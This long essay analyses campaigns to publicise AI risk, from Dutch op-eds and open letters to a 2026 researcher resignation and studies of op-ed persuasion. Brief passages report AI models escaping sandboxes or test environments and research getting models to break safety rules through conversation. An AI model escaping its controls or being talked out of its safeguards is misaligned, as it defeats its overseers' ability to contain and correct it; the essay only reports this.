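The Netherlands has few national newspapers, so a small group can get to know many of the people who edit them. In 2021 the founders of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, set out to do this, using their own money and planning to write op-eds. Other campaigners have tried open letters, radio lectures, free courses and television advertising. In September 2026, a researcher who resigned from an AI company probably got more airtime in a week than most of these campaigns did in a year, though he had little control over how broadcasters used it.

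### Op-eds in the Netherlands

The Observatory's founders first set up a website, a board and a legal entity, so that an editor who looked them up would find an organisation. They got endorsements from academics who already knew the subject, and hired a freelance media adviser who had been a well-known journalist and a member of parliament. They then wrote op-eds about existential risk, sometimes with an academic as co-author, sent them to journalists who had shown an interest, and tried again if a newspaper rejected them.

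The Observatory aimed to increase the number of articles on existential risk in major Dutch outlets by 25%. In 2021, national newspapers printed seven articles on AI and existential risk without its help. The Observatory added two, one in *De Telegraaf*, the country's largest newspaper, and one in *Het Parool*, an Amsterdam daily. This was an increase of 29%, which met the target.

The percentage makes the campaign look more effective than it was, because a single article would have produced a rise of 14%. The two newspapers together claimed about 1.2 million readers, 540,000 in print, but most readers skip most op-eds. Still, the work cost little, and within about a year leading newspapers had printed four of the group's six op-eds. The articles were also long enough to make an argument and a proposal, such as more public money for AI safety research.

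The Observatory also claims that op-eds led other people to take up the subject. In 2022 a technology and privacy columnist at *NRC Handelsblad*, a leading Dutch newspaper, wrote about existential risk from AI as a real possibility. Another journalist planned a long article and suggested a public debate. The group also met the chair of the Dutch parliament's committee on digital affairs. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so its release can't have caused this interest.

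The op-eds may not explain why the columnist took up the subject either. Observatory staff also organised drinks where journalists could meet researchers, and they concluded that journalists learned mostly through personal conversation. The columnist might have come to the subject through one of these contacts, or independently. The op-eds may have helped mainly by giving staff something respectable to show journalists they had just met.

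The group had seen a few dozen mainstream articles by other people on existential risk and thought that more than 90% of them avoided misquotation and distortion, which is better than many effective altruists would have expected. The group wanted coverage, so it may have judged generously, but it gave at least a rough count, and the dispute over whether to talk to journalists mostly lacked such counts.

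The Observatory then turned to American outlets. In 2023 its director, Otto Barten, co-wrote op-eds for *Time* magazine. By then, ChatGPT had made editors keen on AI. Getting such articles published doesn't show that they change readers' minds, though the group's own surveys suggested that they do.

A new finding can get a campaigner more prominent newspaper coverage than an opinion can. In February 2026, an Australian speaker on AI safety got research onto the front page of Sydney's *Daily Telegraph* by showing that ordinary conversation could get AI models to break their safety rules. Melbourne's *Herald Sun* covered related research the same day, and two interviews on Sky News Australia followed. All three outlets belong to News Corp, so the coverage may have spread from one enthusiastic editor. But the demonstration gave that editor something to report, and a reporter could easily try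 it.

### Short statements with famous names

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no company did. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among the more than 30,000 people who eventually signed it. Reporters also covered the discovery that some early signatures were fake, which was less helpful to the campaign.

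The letter also created an opportunity for a much more alarming message. Within a day of its release, *Time* published an op-ed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who thought a pause was far too weak and predicted that everyone on Earth would die. The next day a Fox News reporter quoted the op-ed at the White House briefing, which brought it to national television, where viewers saw officials and reporters laugh at it.

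In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded by assuring people that the government was looking carefully at the subject. He had met the three company heads the week before, so he already knew about the subject, but the statement made him talk about it in public.

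A text like this makes a slow-moving danger easier for editors to cover, because its release gives them a dated event to report. It is short enough for a bulletin, whereas the pause letter would take about three minutes to read aloud. Editors can report that the signatories think AI could kill everyone without deciding whether they are right, and anyone can check the list of names. A long list also lets each outlet mention a signatory its audience knows.

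The Future of Life Institute used this last advantage in October 2025, when it published a 30-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan; Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. Many headlines began with Harry and Meghan. They are not AI experts, but their names put the word "superintelligence" in front of people who read royal news and skip technology news. The combination of Bannon and Rice was surprising enough to be newsworthy, and it made the statement harder to dismiss as partisan.

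A statement short enough for a news bulletin leaves out how the danger arises. Betts found that most New Zealand references to AI risk lacked this explanation, and a one-sentence statement adds to the problem. Editors also have less reason to run a third warning from Hinton and Bengio than the first, and organisers can't keep finding unexpected signatories indefinitely. In Britain, ControlAI sought support from politicians instead of celebrities. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Unlike celebrities, these supporters can later ask questions in Parliament.

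CAIS had planned to follow its statement with a much broader campaign. In 2025 it hired John Sherman to run its public engagement and promised emotional video advertisements, print placements, work with influencers and a national spokesman for radio and television. It parted with Sherman soon afterwards over the remark about burning down laboratories, which came from an old podcast. Relying on one spokesman is cheap and gives producers a familiar voice, but a past remark by that person can end the campaign.

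### Lectures and documentaries

Stuart Russell, one of AI's best-known critics, delivered the BBC's annual Reith Lectures in December 2021, about a year before chatbots became widely known. Russell is a British computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. His lectures filled four hours on Radio 4, a national station. They covered the future of AI, weapons, jobs and a way of designing machines that remain uncertain about what people want, and so have a reason to let people switch them off.

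Few other broadcast formats give a speaker so much control. The BBC picks the lecturer, who writes the talk, delivers it without interruption and then takes questions from an audience. Russell could spend several minutes on the story of King Midas, who starved after wishing for everything he touched to turn to gold, to explain why a machine that does exactly what it is told can be dangerous. A guest on a breakfast programme would not have had time for both the story and the explanation.

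Even Reith lecturers don't have the final say over what the BBC broadcasts. In 2025 the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, whose final lecture was about AI, complained publicly that the BBC had cut a sentence about Donald Trump's corruption from his first. The BBC had acted on legal advice. News reports about the series then concentrated on the missing sentence.

Radio 4 has a weekly audience of 8.7 million, so a lecture it broadcasts can reach at most that many people, and far fewer must hear the whole hour. These listeners have also chosen a speech station, and many already follow serious news. Russell's lectures probably mattered more to policymakers, teachers and journalists than to drivers listening to Heart.

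Television producers have tried harder to surprise people. In October 2025, Channel 4's current affairs series *Dispatches* set a doctor, a lawyer and other professionals against AI tools in a programme called *Will AI Take My Job?* At the end, the presenter revealed that she was computer-generated. The reveal was good television and made the point about jobs better than a statistic, but newspapers mostly wrote about the presenter. Someone who read only those reports would have learned that AI can imitate a person, but not how the professionals performed against the AI tools.

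The feature documentary *The AI Doc* reached American cinemas in March 2026. Its directors interviewed people who expect catastrophe, people who expect abundance and the heads of several AI companies. People who buy cinema tickets are an even more self-selected audience than Radio 4 listeners. The film's publicity may have reached more general listeners than the film itself, because chat shows readily book directors who have a film coming out.

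### Courses, ministers and Super Bowl advertisements

Campaigners who want people to use AI have generally had more money, and they usually give the audience something to do. The best-known example is Elements of AI, a free online course that the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor opened in 2018. They aimed to teach the basics to 1% of Finns, or about 55,000 people. Employers publicly pledged to train their staff, which gave local newspapers a company to write about. The organisers met their target within a couple of years.

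In 2019 Finland's government paid to translate the course into the other official languages of the European Union, with a new goal of reaching 1% of EU citizens, more than four million people, by the end of 2021. Worldwide registrations passed one million only after that date, and many people who register for free online courses never finish them. The target had worked in Finland, a small country with enthusiastic employers, but it did not work across the EU, where no national campaigns accompanied the translations.

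| Campaign | Purpose | Spending | Reach or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements of AI, European edition, from 2019 | Teach the basics of AI | about €1.7 million | Over 1 million registrations worldwide, counting earlier ones |
| OpenAI's Super Bowl film, 2025 | Present AI as progress | reportedly $14 million | About 128 million viewers on average for the game |
| Build American AI, from late 2025 | Win support for a single national AI law | $10 million | Television and online advertising across the United States |
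| AI Skills Hub, Britain, 2026 | Direct workers to AI courses | £4.1 million contract | Part of a plan to train 10 million workers by 2030 |

In January 2026 the British government raised its training target from 7.5 million workers to 10 million and offered every adult free short courses. The announcement got a day of largely friendly coverage. Critics then noticed that the consultancy PwC had built the accompanying website under a £4.1 million contract, and that much of the site consisted of links to courses elsewhere. Stories about government spending on poor websites have long been popular, and they require no knowledge of AI. Anyone who promotes skills should expect reporters to check what the public got for its money, and should have an answer ready before the launch.

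The airtime for OpenAI's one-minute Super Bowl ad cost most of what Action 2000 spent on its entire campaign about the millennium bug, ignoring inflation. The ad reached a very large general audience, few of whom had tuned in for technology. Action 2000 could ask firms to check their computers, whereas OpenAI mainly asked viewers to think of AI as an advance like fire and the wheel.

Companies have better evidence about their campaigns when they sell a product. Anthropic's advertisements at the 2026 Super Bowl mocked plans to put advertising in ChatGPT, and the bank BNP Paribas estimated that daily users of Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, rose by 11% afterwards. The dispute between two AI companies was also easy for journalists to cover and for any sports fan to follow, but it told viewers almost nothing about AI's benefits or dangers.

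No similar figure shows that advertising has made Americans like AI more. *Fox News* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the channel, cited surveys by Gallup and the Pew Research Center in September 2026 showing that most Americans were still concerned about AI and that their views of data centres had become more negative. Opinion might have worsened faster without the advertisements, but people also had rising bills and alarming news to weigh against them.

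### A resignation becomes the top story

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which models had broken out of their test environments. Yet in August, most people in Engagious's focus groups had not heard that an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox. Such a story is difficult for a general newsroom because it has no person to focus on, and a producer has to explain what a sandbox is before listeners can see why escaping one matters.

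Jacob Coxon, 27, gave producers someone to interview when he announced on X on the evening of 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The *Wall Street Journal* published a story within hours, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026).

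His former colleagues then made the story bigger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Reporters could therefore quote a senior employee who agreed with the critic, rather than the denial a company normally gives as the other side of the story.

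The next day, coverage spread well beyond technology sites. *Newsday*, a Long Island newspaper, ran the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and the Minnesota public radio network MPR News (2026) published it online under the same headline. News agencies matter because one reporter's article can serve hundreds of newsrooms that have nobody to write their own.

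Each outlet also set its own tone. After Coxon appeared on CNN with Anderson Cooper, the celebrity news site TMZ told readers that they didn't have to worry about AI wiping out the world "yet" (*Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears*, 2026). A Fox News Radio programme discussed him alongside the Republican convention and a proposal to send adults $5,000 each (Brothers, 2026, *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Escalates with Dire Warnings from Tech World*). People who never seek out AI news come across it in roughly this way, among unrelated stories.

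The coverage also contained small errors. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), about Coxon's appearance on a Sunday politics programme, called him a former safety researcher, but he had helped to build the models, which arguably makes his warning more striking. Hopkins reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10% within the next decade, but paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a software blog, wrote "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten.

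By 14 September, AI was the top story on the evening news of all three main American networks. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Bonilla (2026) praised CBS for letting viewers decide and complained that ABC and NBC had echoed hysterical fears. A day later, Atlanta's daily newspaper ran a much calmer headline, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (AJC, 2026), and reported that the warnings had revived a long-running debate.

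The thread had 104 million views within a day and 169 million by 13 September, by paddo's count 28 times as many as Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint. X counts a view whenever a post appears on somebody's screen, so the number of readers was much lower. The comparison with Leike is more useful because views of both threads were counted the same way. A resignation alone doesn't guarantee this much attention. When Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, many reports dwelt on his plan to study poetry. Coxon was blunter, colleagues backed him, and his thread followed a summer of incidents, but no one can tell which of these mattered most.

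For about a week, the reaction crossed party lines. In *Ex-Anthropic Researcher's Apocalyptic Warning That AI May 'Kill Us All' Sends Chills*, Gilmour (2026) described responses from liberal and conservative commentators, politicians and investors. By 18 September, President Trump had called the fear of extinction a "hoax", and Graham (2026), in *BROADCAST BIAS*, an opinion article for Fox News, had compared the networks' coverage to panic over global warming. Decoding Fox News reviewed 20 hours of the channel's output from that week and concluded that the channel had defended the AI industry. This looks like the start of the party-political argument that Ben Pace feared in 2023.

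Committed critics wrote these accounts of the coverage. Graham helps run NewsBusters, the site that published Bonilla's complaint, so their articles are closer to one opinion than two. But both sides agree that ABC and NBC led with the warnings and that Fox was sceptical.

### Whether somebody orchestrated the alarm

Within two days of the post, some commentators argued that the panic was too sudden to be natural. Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, pointed out that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulation. Thorne (2026), in *The Birth of a Panic*, called the panic an orchestrated launch. The timing proves little, because American politicians have had AI bills before them for most of the past three years, so a resignation in almost any month would have coincided with one.

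The plainest version of the charge came from an editorial that Welborn (2026) reposted as *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*. It argued that in public relations "there are no accidents", so somebody must be behind any subject that suddenly becomes popular. No evidence could count against that rule. The editorial's list of earlier warnings, including Stephen Hawking's in 2014 and the extinction statement of 2023, also undermines its argument. Organised campaigners with far more famous names had not produced this reaction before, so organisation alone can't explain the one in 2026.

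The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has long worked to build human-level AI and opposes efforts to stop it, made a better case. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) traced Coxon's links to effective altruism. In 2021, before working on large AI models, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics. In 2022 he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel admits that the exact sum is second-hand, and he thinks Coxon's fear is sincere.

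If these details are right, general audiences heard an incomplete story. Many reports presented Coxon as an AI builder who had become frightened by his own work, but he had apparently been worried before he took the job. Any profile should mention this, for the same reason that NBC should have mentioned who funded its reporter's fellowship. But the scholarship in 2022 doesn't show that anyone told him to resign in 2026. People often choose work because of what they already believe, and Coxon openly told *Time* that he hoped to explain the next few years of AI to the public.

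A more damaging report appeared on 25 September. In *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, Smith (2026) wrote that a PR firm had been involved, although Coxon had denied having outside help. Smith's site, RedState, is conservative and was relaying other people's reporting. Its owner, Townhall Media, also owns the sites that published Thorne and Welborn, so the three articles are not separate investigations.

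It matters a lot when the firm started. An unknown 27-year-old with a hundred interview requests could sensibly hire someone to handle them. But if the firm was working before 8 September, it may have chosen the day and brought in the *Wall Street Journal*. Some preparation is likely, because Coxon had already given the newspaper an interview when its story came out a few hours after his post. Offering one outlet a story in advance is ordinary practice, and companies routinely do it for new products.

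Coxon's first post and the *Journal*'s story may therefore have been planned. The rest is harder to explain that way. A PR firm can book CNN, but it can't make Anthropic's own staff agree with a critic in public, and it probably wouldn't have asked for TMZ's "yet" or the president's "hoax". Denying the help did more harm than getting it. Listeners might not mind that a nervous engineer had an adviser, but a false answer gives them a reason to doubt everything else he said.

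### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics of the technology industry suspected the industry itself of organising the campaigns. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accused it of talking the press into "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish". On this view, a company that warns its product might end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is, and drawing attention away from more ordinary faults. Bode does think that badly made AI could kill people on a large scale, but complains that reporters covered a fantasy instead.

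The suspicion has some basis. The heads of three AI companies signed the extinction statement and kept building AI. Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares on the stock market that autumn, and investors might well pay more for a technology that its makers describe as close to superhuman.

Coxon himself fits the theory poorly. He called his employer irresponsible, and he gave up his equity in the company to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an interview for the news site Axios. He left two months before his share options were due to vest, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, an Indian newspaper's account of the same interview. He may still gain, since fame will help him in the public work he wants to do next. But a company using such warnings as marketing would be unlikely to have its head of alignment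 science announce, ahead of a stock-market listing, that it has no plan for making its future products safe.

The company's later response fits the charge better. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that he mostly agreed with Coxon, according to paddo, but he also set out how the company would keep building. By agreeing, Amodei turned an accusation against Anthropic into evidence of its candour. He has also worried publicly about these dangers for years, so he may have meant it. He could be sincere and still benefit, and a reporter who wants to test him can ask what the company has stopped doing.

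The two charges are hard to reconcile. Bonilla thought the media were helping the AI industry get regulation that would protect it from competitors, and Bode thought the industry had fooled the media. Goertzel described outsiders who entered the industry to slow it down. If Coxon was working for a movement that wants to restrain AI companies, he was not also working to sell their products, though executives could still use what he started.

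### What campaigns added to events

Coxon's resignation drew far more attention than the planned campaigns. The Observatory worked for most of a year to place two articles. Coxon's post led the national news on three networks in six days, and cost very little compared with the $14 million OpenAI spent on a minute of airtime. This comparison favours events, though, because it sets the most successful resignation against fairly typical campaigns. Leike's and Sharma's departures and the summer's incidents attracted much less notice than Coxon's resignation.

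Planned campaigns delivered a particular message better than the September coverage in the United States did. Dutch readers got a full argument and a proposal, Russell's listeners got an explanation of why a machine might resist being switched off, and Finns got a course. Americans mostly heard that a young man was frightened and that his bosses agreed. Viewers who wanted to act had to find out for themselves what they could do.

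Earlier campaigns may also have helped September's story. By 2026, three years of statements had made extinction from AI a familiar idea, so editors could describe Coxon's warning as the return of an old debate rather than a stranger's wild claim. Hardly anyone at the White House laughed this time, although the president's dismissal was no kinder. The same post would have needed much more explanation in 2021, when Dutch newspapers were printing seven articles a year on the subject, though it is impossible to know how people would have reacted.

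Campaigners can't schedule a resignation, and arranging one would confirm the worst suspicions about them, but they can decide in advance what to offer when the next event comes. A group with a local expert and one specific request ready could have used the week after 8 September to tell regional stations what the networks had left out. People who stress AI's benefits needed to prepare too. While bulletins were full of warnings about AI, a hospital with a working AI service and an honest account of its limits would have given producers an unusually good example of the other side.

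## What coverage changes in readers and listeners

When AI led the American evening news in September 2026, audience figures could measure how many people watched, but not how many remembered the story a week later, believed it, worried about it or acted on it.

Campaigners often blur these outcomes when they describe a success. For a newspaper article about criminals who clone voices, they differ like this:

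| Outcome | Meaning | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | People had a chance to see the article | Count the people who opened it |
| Awareness | The subject comes to mind without a prompt | Ask people to name some kinds of fraud |
| Belief | People think the claim is true or likely | Ask how easily a criminal could copy a voice |
| Concern | People worry about it | Ask how it compares with burglary |
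| Action | People do something | Count the families that agree on a password |

Fewer people usually remain at each stage, but the stages don't always follow in this order. Many American voters, for example, believe that AI could cause human extinction but don't rank it among the most important issues. Conversely, a frightening headline can leave somebody uneasy about AI without a clear idea of what it might do. Campaigners may be tempted to report reach because they can count it on the day of publication, but those who want a new law need people to act.

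### What an op-ed does to its readers

Some of the best evidence that a single newspaper article can change opinions comes from *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018). The researchers took five op-eds that American publications had printed, all arguing for libertarian policies such as a flat income tax or vouchers for veterans' health care. They recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly gave each person one op-ed or none. Everyone then answered questions about all five subjects, and did so again after 10 and 30 days.

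The researchers assigned the op-eds at random, so apart from chance differences, the groups differed only in what they read. They could also check whether an op-ed about the railways changed opinions about tax, which would have suggested that people were giving more libertarian answers to please the researchers. With few exceptions, each op-ed affected opinions only on its own subject.

The op-eds moved readers towards the author's position by 0.43 to 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers counted people as agreeing with the author if they scored above the midpoint of the group that had read nothing. By this measure, about 70% of readers agreed, compared with 50% of non-readers. About half the effect had gone after ten days, but the rest hardly shrank over the next 20. Coppock and colleagues suggest that an article briefly brings certain considerations to mind and also gives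 readers information that lasts.

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby repeated the experiment with four of the op-eds on 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, academics, bankers and other professionals. The average effect was 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.52 for the general sample, according to *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which corrects several of the paper's figures but does not change its conclusions. A campaigner should therefore expect an op-ed to have some effect on a minister's views, but a smaller one than on ordinary readers' views.

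An op-ed can also persuade people of a position that most experts reject. One of the five argued that natural causes contribute to climate change and that politicians were bullying scientists who questioned alarming claims. It had the smallest effect on the general sample, but it still persuaded people. Op-eds can therefore help people who dismiss the dangers of AI as well as people who warn about them. Two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. According to the paper, Cato scholars wrote four of the op-eds. The institute also paid the participants, but it had agreed that the researchers could publish whatever they found.

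The participants were paid to read an article and spent two to four minutes on it, whereas a newspaper's readers can turn the page. Coppock and colleagues therefore accept that their effects may be an upper bound. They assume that at most one in four readers of the opinion pages reads a particular op-ed, which gives one in the *New York Times* about half a million readers, or roughly 0.2% of American adults. If a tenth of those readers change their minds, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points, which is far too little to detect in any poll.

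Op-eds also change minds cheaply. Coppock and colleagues found that firms charged between $5,000 and $25,000 to write and place an op-ed, and estimated a cost of 50 cents to $3 per changed mind. A small group can therefore get good value from an op-ed that makes no visible difference to public opinion.

Experiments outside the laboratory have found weaker effects. In one that Coppock and colleagues describe, researchers sent people in Virginia the *Washington Post*, the more conservative *Washington Times* or no newspaper. They found little difference in what people knew or thought about political events, though both newspapers increased support for the Democratic candidate for governor. In another, newspaper stories clearly changed only one of 17 measures when researchers moved the experiment outside the laboratory. Because many participants may not have read the newspapers, these experiments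 give a fairly realistic estimate of the effect of delivering a newspaper to a household but a poor estimate of the effect of reading an article.

By contrast, Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz studied readers of British newspapers that switched their support to Labour in 1997 and found large effects on how they voted. A newspaper that backs a party gives its readers the same message repeatedly, from a source they chose. For an AI campaigner, the nearest equivalent would be a newspaper that adopted the cause, which is much harder to arrange than an op-ed.

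### News on randomly chosen dates

The effect of ordinary news is difficult to measure because editors cover what their readers already care about. If people talk more about immigration in a week with many stories about it, the stories may have started the conversation or followed it. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) distinguished these possibilities by randomizing when stories appeared.

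They had to persuade journalists to help. Harvard Magazine's *How news outlets have the power to change conversation* notes that letting researchers dictate topics and publication dates would break any reputable outlet's code of ethics. After nearly five years of negotiation, the researchers had an arrangement that left most decisions to the newsrooms:

1. The researchers chose one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs.
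2. Between two and five outlets volunteered and agreed on a subject within that area. Each planned an article, and its journalists chose the angle and wrote it.
3. The researchers found two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar, and chance decided in which of them the articles would run.
4. In the other week, the outlets carried on as usual.

The researchers could turn down a subject outside the policy area, and outlets could withdraw before the random draw. The team repeated this procedure 35 times with 33 mostly small outlets between October 2014 and March 2016, and compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks.

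On the first day, the articles increased the number of posts by 19%, or about 4,400. Over the week they led to 13,166 extra posts, an increase of about 10%. The researchers describe this as a rise of 62.7%, which is easy to misread because it divides the whole week's extra posts by the number of posts on one average day. The effect had almost disappeared by the sixth day.

About 3,300 more people than usual also posted about the subject on the first day, and the effect was similar for men and women, for Democrats and Republicans, and in every region. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points in the direction of the articles. The experiment can't show whether some users changed their minds or the articles encouraged people who already agreed to speak up.

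This is good evidence that news coverage leads to a modest form of action, since posting in public takes more effort than answering a survey. Three small outlets publishing on the same day were enough to prompt it. This suggests to campaigners that coverage in several local newspapers in one week may have more effect than coverage in one of them every few months, and that people stop talking about the subject within days unless something new happens.

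However, AI was not one of the 11 policy areas, and Twitter's users were never typical of the public. The researchers also chose weeks in which they expected little other news. A story about AI might get little attention during an election campaign and much more during a scandal about an AI company.

The experiment also gives some support to critics of funded journalism who think a funder can influence public debate just by paying for more coverage of a subject. An industry association used outside funding to offer some outlets small payments, and the researchers controlled only the broad topic and the date. Journalists kept control of the content, yet the national conversation changed. The same result suggests that campaigners who mainly want people to discuss AI can leave the angle and tone to journalists.

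### Tests of news items about AI

The Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch group that placed op-eds in national newspapers, has tested whether real news items make people more aware of existential risk from AI. In its first study, described in its *Paper Summary*, ten groups of 50 American or Dutch adults each read an article or watched a video. The items included a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings and opinion articles from the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

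Participants named the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, both before and after an item of coverage. The Observatory counted a participant's awareness as higher if AI entered the list or moved up it. By this measure, awareness rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item, and in 40% on average. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

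Groups of 50 are too small to rank the items reliably. If every item had really affected 40% of people, chance alone would typically have produced a gap of about 20 percentage points between the highest and lowest of the ten results. The actual gap was 38 points, so some items probably worked better than others, but part of the top item's lead may be due to chance.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans and added a question asking them to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

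| Item | Participants with higher awareness | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk (percentage points) | Rise in average concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | about 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | about 9 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
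| Fox News, video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

The two *Time* op-eds show why belief and concern need separate measures. Eliezer Yudkowsky's, which predicted that everyone on Earth would die, raised readers' estimates of the risk by 11 points. The one by Otto Barten, the Observatory's own director, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raised them by only about 4. Yet concern rose by the same amount in both groups. With 50 people in each group, this may be a coincidence, but it gives little support to the idea that a more alarming article must cause more worry.

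The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets work better. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. But the items also differed in length, author and argument, so trust may not explain why some worked better. A fair test would show people the same article under different outlets' names.

### What the tests lack

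The Observatory's tests had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions without seeing the item. Some people change their answer when asked a question twice, if only because they have had ten minutes to think. A control group that read an article about football between the two sets of questions would show how many people do this.

Participants could also easily guess what answer the researchers expected, because they had just read that AI might wipe out humanity and were then asked again what might wipe out humanity. Even those who didn't care about pleasing the researchers would have had AI fresh in their minds, so the question was partly a test of short-term memory. The Observatory didn't check whether the effect lasted, and relied on research into other subjects to suggest that about half of it would.

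Its scoring is also a problem, because it counted a participant whose estimate rose from 10% to 11% as a success and one whose estimate fell from 50% to 5% as showing no effect, as a reader of the Observatory's summary pointed out. The average estimates avoid this problem, and they did rise, but they still come from people who knew what the article was meant to make them think.

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, which did have a control group, found smaller effects. Besides the quarter-point rise on a five-point scale, they found a 0.31-point rise in belief in a catastrophe on a ten-point scale, which was no longer statistically significant after correction. Reading five headlines with their opening lines is a weaker experience than watching a full CNN report, so the two sets of results are compatible, but the difference does suggest that part of the Observatory's effect came from how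 it asked its questions.

### When readers also see the counterarguments

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports less encouraging results from four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. The polls were run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out humanity or leave it largely powerless, read one short argument that AI poses this danger, and then gave a new estimate.

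In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The Observatory's method would have counted the 20% as becoming more worried and left out the 15%. When nearly as many people lower their estimates as raise them, much of the movement is probably random.

AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, presented as a reason to fear for humanity, that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It raised estimates less than most of the real arguments did, but participants rated it the third most convincing of the eleven. Some people were evidently not reading closely, or were rating how sensible the text sounded. One participant gave an argument four out of five for persuasiveness and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

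The real argument that did worst was that many experts take the risk seriously, although campaigners use it constantly. A reader of the results suggested that this was because the text gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates, while participants' own average was 24%. People who started well above 5% might reasonably have lowered their estimates. This gives campaigners a reason to find out what an audience already believes before quoting a number.

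The first poll is the most relevant to broadcasting, though only 40 people took part, because British broadcasters often have to include an opposing view, and a good presenter will raise objections even where they don't. AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument in that poll, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Tests that show people only one side of the case therefore probably overestimate the effect of a discussion programme. A speaker can at least reply to objections on air, which was not possible in the written poll.

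### How many minds two op-eds might change

In early 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory used research on op-eds to argue that its first two articles had been effective. The newspapers that printed them claimed about 1.2 million readers between them. The group wrote that 15% to 20% of readers change their opinion after reading an op-ed, and that about half of these changes last. Multiplying these figures gives the number of people lastingly persuaded:

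- 1,200,000 × 15% × 50% = 90,000
- 1,200,000 × 20% × 50% = 120,000

This calculation treats everyone who reads the newspaper as if they had read the op-ed. The percentages come from research on people who were shown an op-ed, so they should apply only to readers who saw this one. The result depends heavily on how many did, which nobody knows.

| Share of the newspapers' readers who read the op-ed | People who read it | Persuaded at first | Lastingly persuaded |
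|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,200,000 | 180,000 to 240,000 | 90,000 to 120,000 |
| One in four | 300,000 | 45,000 to 60,000 | 22,500 to 30,000 |
| One in ten | 120,000 | 18,000 to 24,000 | 9,000 to 12,000 |

Coppock and colleagues took one in four as the upper limit for an op-ed among readers of the opinion pages, so one in ten is a reasonable guess for a newspaper's whole readership. The Netherlands has about 10 million people between 20 and 65, according to the Observatory. If one in ten is right, the two op-eds lastingly persuaded the equivalent of about one in a thousand of them.

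Even this lower estimate may be too high. The persuasion rates come from American articles about policies such as taxes and railways, and readers may find it easier to accept a flat tax than the possibility of human extinction. "Lastingly" also means for a month, because Coppock and colleagues did not survey readers after that. Still, persuading 10,000 people would be a respectable result for two unpaid articles. If one of those people was the columnist who later took up the subject, the op-eds may have had more effect through that columnist than through everyone else they persuaded.

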